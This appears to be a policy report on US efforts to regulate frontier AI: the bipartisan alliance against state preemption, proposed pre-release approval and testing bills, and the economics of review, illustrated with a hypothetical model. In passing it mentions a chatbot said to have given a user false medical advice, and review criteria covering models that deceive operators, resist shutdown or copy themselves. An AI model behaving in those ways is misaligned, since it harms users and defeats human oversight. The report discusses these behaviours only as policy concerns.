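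Jayapal replies that market power, surveillance and the pursuit of profit cause both present and future harms, so one charter can deal with both. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she described Sam, a 19-year-old who asked ChatGPT for advice about drugs. By her account, it gave him false medical information and did not alert anyone when he said he was having trouble breathing, and he died in his room. Her charter would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. It would also forbid chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, and the use of AI to deny people housing or health care.

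A single approval test before release could catch some of these harms. Testers could describe Sam's symptoms to a model and check whether the response advised calling an ambulance. They could also submit the same job application under different names and compare the answers. But a fair result in testing would not guarantee fair hiring, because each employer adds its own instructions and data. Companies carry out surveillance, so finding it takes inspectors with access to their records. Job losses depend largely on what employers do after release.

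Jayapal's reply is therefore a much stronger argument for a charter, which can regulate a company's conduct, than for testing each model. But if one charter covered everything, a company with a safe model could lose its permission over a labour dispute, and rules to prevent catastrophe might have to wait while Congress argued about copyright and union seats.

Cantwell would handle the two kinds of harm separately. The audits before release would address catastrophic risks. For decisions about jobs, health care and credit, she wants human oversight and a right to have a qualified person review the result. A rejected job applicant could use that right even if the software used in the decision was far too small for any frontier test.

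## How the two sides came to act together, and where they divide

Conservatives and progressives first defeated the AI industry together in July 2025, by blocking a plan to stop states from regulating AI. They mainly wanted states to keep the right to pass and enforce their own laws, and few of them were asking for federal approval of models at the time.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Opposition to the moratorium formed only after the House had passed the package. Woolf reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the package and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

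In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. Under the first version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund. A later version put only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure at risk, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Sanders, union leaders, Bannon and many religious conservatives all opposed the plan. Rep. Matsui's office (2025) later counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers among the opponents. The left and right also agreed more than usual on their reasons. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republican senators who rebelled warned of deepfakes (realistic AI impersonations), lost jobs and an attack on states' rights. Most Democrats could have made the same arguments about deepfakes and jobs.

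Republicans could pass a budget package without Democratic votes, but they held only 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. If all the Democrats and independents voted to remove the moratorium, they would need only four Republicans to join them. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin already opposed it, so Cruz needed to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican critic.

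On Sunday 29 June, the two agreed on a compromise. The moratorium would last five years, and states could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, as long as these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law that made a company redesign its chatbot for children would be a burden, and the state might have to prove in court that it was not an undue one. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws their drafters had in mind. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, called the new version "dangerously worse" because the burden test would also reach long-standing common law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argued instead that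 the moratorium already exempted general laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, and that the compromise merely named a few more.

The deal lasted about a day. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and on Monday night she abandoned it, saying it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", MeriTalk reported. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it early on Tuesday by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

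That margin exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove the measure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", so there was little to gain from defending it. Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass national laws on children's safety and privacy first. Those laws would themselves have overridden state laws.

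### A second defeat, followed by an executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. They wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that Congress almost always passes. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

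Both camps claimed credit for keeping AI preemption out of the NDAA. *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), published by the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, credited a coalition of Republicans. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation credited parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Scalise gave up on the provision without a vote, so there is no vote count to settle the matter.

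Trump then did part of what Congress had refused to do. On 11 December he signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Like Cruz's plan, the order used broadband money, barring states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI then both sued over Colorado's AI law. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy rights, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons to replace the law, but the alliance's two wins in Congress had clearly not made state laws safe.

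### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel without telling them who else was coming. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) described church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, and progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president sharing a room with MAGA commentators. The guests who spoke to her said Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, had invited them. Leaders of AI companies were among those who endorsed the institute's principles for AI research in 2017, but this time the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests had always come to dominate other events.

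The institute published the resulting declaration on 4 March. It has 33 principles, and at least 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved each one. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have since signed, including Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, also signed, although industry had earlier been excluded.

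Agreement was easier because the principles leave open much of what the signatories disagree about. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, whereas Sanders's bill would ban it permanently. The declaration would also require a review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control, and the reviewers would need the authority to prohibit them. But it does not specify who the reviewers would be, so a progressive could imagine a new federal department and a conservative who dislikes federal departments, independent experts.

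Only one of the declaration's 33 principles is devoted to testing before release, and it covers chatbots. Companies would have to test them, "like drugs", for harms such as making users more suicidal. None of the principles would require companies to get government permission for every frontier model they release, so a signature on the declaration is weak evidence of support for such a requirement.

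Some signatories wanted more than the common text offered. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the union federation, supported "the spirit" of the principles and attached a statement that asked for copyright protection and stronger bargaining rights and warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. Weingarten, the teachers' union leader, helped draft the declaration although she could not get to New Orleans. She told Nguyen that her union had limited influence over lawmakers on its own, and that they would find it harder to ignore an alliance with religious groups and some political opponents.

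### The September letter on the White House framework

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to Trump about the rules for the voluntary reviews he had ordered in June. The White House had shown the rules to selected technology companies but had not published them. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers had generally been left out of the discussions.

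Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signatories accepted that officials might keep some details confidential for national security reasons, but they wanted to see the standards and the structure of the process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They argued that if only the largest companies knew the rules, those companies could gain an advantage over smaller rivals and too much influence over the officials reviewing them. They also pointed out that Congress could hardly write the framework into law without seeing it.

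This was a different alliance from the one behind the Humans First letter in May. The signatories included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left, and R Street and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, on the right. Humans First did not sign. R Street had supported the Blackburn-Cruz compromise the year before, while Public Citizen had opposed it.

Groups that disagree about regulation can still want to read the rules. Americans for Prosperity might use them to argue that voluntary review was turning into licensing, and Public Citizen to argue that it was too weak. Journalists who count the September letter as support for mandatory testing are therefore including some groups that would probably oppose such testing.

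### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

Six days later, nearly 300 people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Blackburn and Blumenthal spoke, as did Republican congressman Chip Roy of Texas and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Scripps News reported that Sanders and Bannon appeared one after the other and that both attacked the power of technology "oligarchs".

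They wanted to use different branches of government. Sanders promoted the bill to ban superintelligence, whereas Bannon said "this is not legislation" and wanted the president to act. Neither route looked promising. The day before, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had great influence over whether Sanders's bill would reach a vote, had said that companies should police safety themselves and that rushed regulation would let China win the race.

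Their disagreement over China is harder to settle. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. Bannon wanted to cut China off and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon would impose this "quarantine" before turning to regulation at home.

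A government can negotiate with a rival while restricting its access to technology. The United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union and limited what Western companies could sell it. The Sanders-Casar bill itself relies partly on export controls. The two proposals are harder to reconcile on American laboratories. Sanders's treaty would require them to stop their most advanced work, because he thinks superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, while Bannon's quarantine would let them continue, at least until he got the domestic rules he also wants.

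### The organisations that connect the camps

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to bring the two sides together. It was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. In Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the institute put the budget of its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, at up to $8 million. The adverts first ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute also works with DeSantis's administration in Florida on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. Because it is a charity, it cannot campaign for candidates.

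Much of the Future of Life Institute's money comes from cryptocurrency. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants in 2015, before he started his own AI company.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concentrates on lobbying and works with both parties. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, but the group praised Hawley for his early opposition to the moratorium. The Alliance for Secure AI, which Steinhauser runs, has more reach among conservatives. It also signed the September letter. Peyton Hornberger, who runs its communications, told Woolf that critics of AI have "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and long-term risks. That helps explain how her group can work with both worried parents and people who fear human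 extinction.

Reports on the moratorium and the assembly describe these two groups' aims but rarely discuss their donors. Humans First's funding is easier to trace because the group began with a loan from the Center for AI Safety.

The moratorium fight is much better evidence that the alliance has independent support than the unity shown in New Orleans and Washington. Governors, attorneys general and unions answer to their own voters or members, and they had opposed the moratorium months before anyone met in New Orleans. A sceptic could reasonably say that the institute, a rich non-profit, manufactured the unity at those events, since it chose the guests and kept the companies out. A 94 per cent approval rate among invited guests is weak evidence of what conservatives or progressives in general think.

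### Why opponents sometimes vote alike

Political scientists call it "ends against the middle" when the far left and far right vote together against moderates. The usual methods for measuring ideology from votes cannot account for this pattern, because they place legislators on a line from left to right and assume that support for any bill rises or falls steadily along it. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2020) shows that one standard method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a democratic socialist, among the most conservative Democrats in the House. She had often voted with Republicans against her own party's bills, because she found them too timid and the Republicans found them too liberal.

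Duck-Mayr and Montgomery used a model based on distance. Suppose a bill sits at 0 on the line, a left-wing member at −2 and a right-wing member at +2. The chance of a yes vote is highest for a member at 0 and falls in both directions. A no vote can come from either side, so the model adds the two chances together:

P(no) = P(no, because the bill is too far right) + P(no, because the bill is too far left)

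The members at −2 and +2 are equally likely to vote no. But each is two units from the bill they both reject and four units from the other member, so an amendment that pleases one will make the bill worse for the other.

If the only choice is between a bill and current law, a left-wing member should accept even a small move to the left. But some members reject small improvements because they are holding out for more. In 2017, Republican Andy Biggs joined every Democrat in opposing his own party's replacement for the Affordable Care Act, arguing that it fell short of full repeal.

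The paper is about measuring ideology and does not test whether such alliances can pass laws. But the model suggests that they should find it easier to block bills than to pass them. Two groups can vote against a bill for opposite reasons, but they have to agree on its text to pass it.

### Can the alliance do more than block?

The record so far fits that prediction. The alliance helped stop preemption twice in 2025, but Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

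The theory may not explain this, though. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one for almost any group in Congress, even one whose members agree about everything. The moratorium vote was also not a typical case of ends against the middle, because the middle voted with the ends. Sanders and Hawley shared an aim, since both wanted states to remain free to restrain AI companies. Although they are far apart on taxes and abortion, they would be fairly close together on a scale of how strictly government should control AI.

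The two sides can write a bill together, as Hawley and Blumenthal have already done. Their testing programme leaves out most of what would divide a wider alliance, such as union rights and the treatment of Chinese researchers. The more a bill emphasises either issue, the more the old left-right disagreements will matter.

In 2026, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a Utah bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed because the president's staff intervened, not because left and right disagreed. Fiefia later unseated a Republican state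 senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Critics have already changed the terms of one compromise in Congress. A June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption. In November, Trahan outlined a revision of the pair's later bill, the Frontier Act, that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The revision would meet one of the main objections to the June draft, but the bill could lose industry support because companies want a single national rule and would still face stricter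 ones in some states.

The two wings might find it easier to agree on chips, since both already favour export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to put stricter export controls into the year-end defence bill, after a scandal involving the chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia.

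## How an approval regime would work, and the case for it

Congress could write an approval law in many ways, and small choices in the text decide whether officials can stop a release. Two bipartisan bills show the range. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would place a testing programme in the Energy Department. The American AI Security Act would send models for testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Only the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would make release depend on the testers' conclusions.

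### Which models need permission

A company can estimate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations in S. 2938. It needs this estimate because its duties under the bill begin when it prepares a training run.

In its May 2026 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed that the government select developers by their finances instead. It argued that a model's abilities now depend partly on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be obsolete. Its test would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Affiliated companies would count as one, so a developer could not avoid the test by splitting up.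 The test could still miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training on the answers of a larger rival's model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on shutting down dangerous systems, uses similar figures but combines them differently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue requirement may suit a law about systems already in wide use, but it would be useless in an approval law because a new model has earned nothing before its release.

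MeriTalk reported that the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would have the Commerce Department write the regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Officials could presumably adjust the rules as training methods improve without a vote of Congress, which S. 2938 requires for a new definition. The NSA already decides which models count as "covered frontier models" for Trump's voluntary reviews, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so Commerce would have a definition to start from.

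### Who should do the testing

Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, accepts that outside organisations can help developers assess their models. But he told a Washington audience in November that such groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Clearances matter because a tester who does not know which details of a weapon's design are secret may fail to recognise a dangerous answer.

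The bill would also have the NSA judge whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency is a less obvious choice for that task because its specialists work on codes and computer networks, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have more of the relevant expertise. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so. Its reviewers might be tempted to keep such an ability for themselves and tell the developer little about it.

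Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It already had agreements with leading AI companies and had evaluated models before. The group wanted CAISI to have at least an advisory role until Congress created a dedicated agency, and suggested that the national laboratories might help, particularly on cybersecurity.

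The administration reportedly planned to rely on experts from the leading AI companies to advise the reviewers. The letter also asked it to add academics and independent research organisations. Otherwise the reviewers would depend for outside expertise on the companies whose products they were judging. Officials would have to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer.

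A 2024 U.S. Senate bill would have set up a different institution, an AI Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, certain chips and companies that rent out computing power. Overseeing chips and rented computing power might let such an office learn of a large training run before the developer applied to release anything. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a process led by NIST to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would establish a framework for testing before deployment, but incident reporting would be voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

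### What counts as passing

A regulator might test how much more a novice could achieve toward building a weapon with the model than with a search engine. Asking only whether the model could help is not a usable standard, because a chemistry textbook could help too. The comparison is fairer to developers, but it becomes a weaker test over time, because once one company has released a model that gives dangerous help, the next can argue that its own model adds nothing to what is already available.

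Officials could also set an absolute limit and refuse any model that crosses it, whatever else is on the market. That would stop the slide, but it might punish an American developer for an ability that anyone could already get from a foreign open-weight model. Or officials could weigh benefits against risks. A model that helps vaccine researchers may also help someone who wants to spread a disease. Officials would need to compare a likely gain in medicine with a small chance of an epidemic, a judgment that intelligence analysts have no special training to make.

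Which dangers a review covers matters as much as how strict its standard is. The Gottheimer-Lawler review would examine serious cyber threats and the three kinds of weapon. It might not cover a model that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown but gave no help with weapons or hacking. S. 2938 would test for both behaviours. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested adding nuclear and explosive dangers to the White House's focus on cybersecurity. It also asked officials to consider deception, self-copying, influence operations and the automation of AI research.

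A law must also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. In a strict approval regime, the developer has the burden of proof, so an inconclusive result means no release. If officials can object only when they have found a danger, the developer can release the model despite an inconclusive result. This choice may well decide more cases than the standard itself, because tests for rare disasters will often be inconclusive.

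### Deadlines, appeals and penalties

Developers want a deadline for the government's decision because delay can harm them as much as hostile officials can. If the government misses the deadline, the law can treat the model as either refused or approved. Refusal by default protects the public when the agency is too overworked to finish its review, but it also lets officials block a model without giving a reason. Approval by default, or deemed clearance, forces the agency to act. It also shifts part of the burden of proof back to the government, because a developer with poor evidence may still get clearance if the reviewers run out of time.

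The Gottheimer-Lawler bill uses deemed clearance. Its reviews last 30 days, and the NSA can take 30 more. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described this as a single extension.

Appeals are a harder problem because the evidence against a model may be classified, and a company would struggle to rebut evidence it was not allowed to read. Congress could let judges or specially cleared lawyers see the evidence, as it has in some terrorism and immigration cases. S. 2938 does not create an appeals process, although a developer could try to sue under the general law on federal agencies.

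Updates are another difficulty because companies change their models constantly, and reviewing every correction would be unworkable. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill requires a new review after "substantial modifications", in MeriTalk's words. Connecting an approved model to a laboratory's robots arguably changes it a great deal without altering its weights, so the regulations would need to specify whether adding tools counts.

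Penalties have to be large enough that a rich company will not simply pay them. The minimum fine in S. 2938 is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is less than 4 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. The bill sets no maximum, however. The Kill Switch Act caps fines at $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for defying an emergency order. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems, according to Crowell & Moring.

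Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that Trump withhold federal contracts from AI companies until they complete an evaluation and get "a greenlight for release", which he could do without a new law. That would amount to an approval requirement for companies that want to sell to the government. A developer with no interest in federal contracts could ignore it, which is one reason the letter also asked for legislation and an enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

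### One model under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A hypothetical company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in S. 2938, and has it ready on 1 March. In the first scenario, S. 2938 is already law and its testing programme is running.

The company's duties began months earlier, before training. By 1 March it has joined the programme and answered every request from the Energy Department.

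It can release Heron that same day because the U.S. Senate bill requires nothing more. The sponsors probably expected testing to come first, but the bill does not require the department to finish, or even start, testing before release.

Suppose the department tests Heron anyway, finds that the model gives detailed help with a nerve agent, and sends its formal report on 1 May. The company can keep selling Heron. The department can recommend ways to contain the danger and report its findings to Congress, which might pass a new law.

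Suppose instead that the department asks for Heron's weights on 1 March, and the company refuses and releases the model the same day. By the end of 30 April, it has been in violation for 61 days and owes at least $61 million. It would owe a daily fine even if it had not released Heron, because refusing the request is itself a violation.

Because the bill's duty to take part is vague, the department might also use it to delay Heron by asking for more data on 10 March and again on 1 April. A cautious company might wait until summer for a letter confirming that it had complied, even though the law did not require one.

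The bill could also require developers to join the programme before it exists. The Energy Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set it up, but the bill does not delay the developers' duty to take part until then. If it became law on 1 February, the programme might not exist until 2 May, so the company might be unable to join on 1 March. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to do the impossible, but its lawyers might still advise it to wait.

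The gaps make more sense given the bill's stated purpose, which is to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. Hawley and Blumenthal thus left the decision about licences to a future Congress. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the department would have to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", which would be a far more drastic step than licensing.

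### The same model under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill

Now suppose the American AI Security Act is in force instead and the Commerce Department's rules cover Heron. On 1 March the company gives the NSA full access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Assume the review period starts that day.

The first 30 days end on 31 March. If the NSA has finished and has no recommendations, the company can release Heron at once. If the agency recommends changes, the company must generally make them before release. For example, if the NSA wants Heron to refuse requests for working attack code, and the company needs two weeks to retrain and check the model, the public gets Heron on 14 April.

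If the reviewers need more time, they can take until 30 April. If they have not finished by then, the company can release Heron on 1 May without the changes they might have wanted. The NSA can therefore delay the release for about 60 days without finishing its review, and for longer only if it finishes and makes recommendations.

The agency would probably refuse a model by recommending something the company could not do. Suppose that on 30 April the NSA tells the company to remove Heron's ability to find unknown software flaws. Heron finds them because it understands code well, and the company cannot remove that ability without ruining Heron's programming. Heron then stays unreleased, with no date for a new decision. MeriTalk's account describes no separate power to refuse a model outright, but an agency whose recommendations bind developers has little need for one.

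Suppose instead that Heron came out in April and the company finishes a much stronger version on 1 July. If the changes are substantial, the NSA reviews the model again until 31 July, or 30 August with an extension. A developer that makes major upgrades every three months could be waiting for reviews for up to two-thirds of the year. It would probably combine its improvements into fewer, larger releases, which would make each review more important.

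Gottheimer says he wants to let the country deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way". He complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the president's voluntary system lacked "real teeth". His bill gives the NSA far more power than S. 2938 gives the Energy Department, but if the NSA has too few reviewers, it could lose much of that power by missing its deadlines.

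### Why companies might release too soon

The economic case for approval begins with who pays for the damage a model causes. Suppose that releasing Heron would earn its developer $5 billion and give users another $5 billion in benefits, but that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the total gain of $10 billion, so society would be better off without the release.

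The company's own expected loss is smaller, because its victims can recover no more than the company is worth, however much they have lost. If it is worth $200 billion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $2 billion. It stands to earn $5 billion, so it will release the model. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full judgment against it. Lawsuits may still deter smaller harms, such as bad medical advice, where the company can afford the damages.

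This reasoning supports some kind of public control, but not necessarily approval. Congress could instead require developers to carry insurance, or tax the riskiest models. But both remedies require someone to put a price on a disaster that has never happened, and neither would prevent a release that nobody can undo.

Publishing Heron's weights would be such a release. Even if the company keeps the weights and can switch the model off, an attacker may already have copied the instructions for a pathogen. A short delay can be worth a lot in such cases. Suppose a 60-day review costs $1 billion in lost sales and benefits, and the expected damage without it is $20 billion. The review would pay for itself if it prevented one disaster in twenty.

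The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If it were one in 10,000, the expected damage would be only $200 million, and even a perfect review would cost more than it saved. The calculation also leaves out safe models that officials wrongly block. Supporters and opponents of approval often disagree about these probabilities, and nobody has a reliable way to measure them.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an influential version of the case in their 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and that a model's abilities can spread widely. They called for safety standards, reporting to regulators and a way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option for enforcement. Their first two points are good reasons to examine a model before release.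 The third also suggests that officials should protect model weights from theft long before a developer applies for approval.

### Making companies produce evidence

Requiring approval would also change what companies learn about their models. To find out whether Heron would help an amateur make a virus, a developer could recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and compare how the two groups did on harmless laboratory tasks. The study might take months. A bad result would hurt sales and a good one would win few customers, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for the study, but it would pay if it could not sell Heron otherwise.

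Mandatory testing provides part of this benefit. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could obtain Heron's weights and run its own study. But the department would have to fund and organise the study, and a company could release the model before the results came in. An approval law gives the developer a reason to finish the study early and do it well, provided the law puts the burden of proof on the developer. Deemed clearance weakens that incentive, because a company may gain by submitting a confusing file and waiting for the deadline to pass.

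The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of a regulator that gets companies to produce evidence. A drug company spends years on clinical trials largely because it cannot sell the drug without them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, emphasized the value of the FDA's power to make companies produce information, as well as its power to keep unsafe products off the market, in its 2024 study *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. After Anthropic's Mythos appeared, senior White House officials spoke of considering a mandatory FDA-style system, according to LawAI.

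### How far the drug comparison goes

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. This was a form of deemed clearance, and the NSA would face the same 60-day limit under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill after one extension.

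In 1960 an American company applied under that system to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, doubted the evidence and repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. During the delay, doctors elsewhere linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

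A supporter of approval could conclude from this that the NSA should be able to pause the review deadline when a developer's application is incomplete. A developer could answer that an official with that power can delay any model indefinitely, and that Kelsey was right but not every official will be. Congress might limit the power by listing in advance what a complete application must contain.

The FDA also gets involved earlier than regulators would under either AI bill. Both bills concentrate on release to outsiders, although S. 2938 lets officials request information during training. A drug company generally needs FDA clearance to begin human trials, and then tests the drug on small groups before larger ones. AI developers could similarly give a new model to vetted testers, then to a few businesses and finally to the public, and the regulator could ask for evidence at each stage.

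The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to the product, because a drug is the same chemical in the laboratory and the pharmacy, while a model changes with its tools, instructions and updates. *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, defines "approval regulation" as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend at least partly on their results. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and many different companies are involved in building and using a system.

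Uncertainty about harm is the most serious of these. Drug trials work because researchers can give a medicine to thousands of patients and count the side effects. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a reaction that affects one person in 1,000. The AI dangers that most worry officials involve a determined attacker who may try something no tester thought of, or a model that behaves differently outside the test. A regulator would learn little about either danger by adding more ordinary users to a trial.

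Other differences between drugs and AI models strengthen the case for a check before release. A dangerous drug mainly hurts the people who take it, and regulators can recall it, at least from pharmacies. Neither is true of a published model that helps someone engineer a disease.

Approval before sale would leave some dangers unaddressed. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, and concluded that controls before release were "necessary but insufficient". It wanted developers to report serious incidents and near misses whether or not they had released the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew a similar lesson from the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It wanted scrutiny to continue throughout a model's life and to cover the products that other companies build on it.

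The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, such as high blood pressure, and weighs its risks against its benefits for those patients. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, but a regulator could set similar limits by approving a model for certain customers. Hospitals and vetted security teams, for example, could use abilities that were blocked in the public version. Officials would then have options besides approving or rejecting a model outright, but they would have to check who was using it as well as how it behaved in tests.

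## The middle position of audits and emergency powers

Some lawmakers would let companies release frontier models without permission if the companies tested the models, published the results and let outsiders check their work. Officials could step in only if they could show that a model was dangerous. The most detailed plan of this kind is the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

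### Why stop short of approval

Approval delays every model to stop the few that are dangerous. Suppose a 60-day review of a model like the hypothetical Heron costs $1 billion in lost sales and benefits, and officials review 20 such models a year. One of them is as dangerous as Heron, with expected damage of $20 billion. The reviews would cost $20 billion in total, as much as they saved even if they always caught the dangerous model. If officials instead used an emergency power and caught that model only half the time, the expected cost would be about $10.5 billion, with $10 billion from damage when they missed it and half a billion from delays.

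The result changes if dangerous models are common. If four of the 20 were like Heron, the reviews would still cost $20 billion but would prevent $80 billion in expected damage. Officials using an emergency power would have to catch nearly four in five dangerous models to do as well. The middle position therefore makes the most sense if dangerous models are rare and officials can find them without holding up all the others.

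Audits and emergency powers also give officials less room to abuse their power than an approval law would. Under an approval law, an official who dislikes a company can keep asking it for more evidence. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary would have to give written reasons for stopping a model and defend them at a hearing. That may appeal to conservatives who distrust both the AI companies and Washington.

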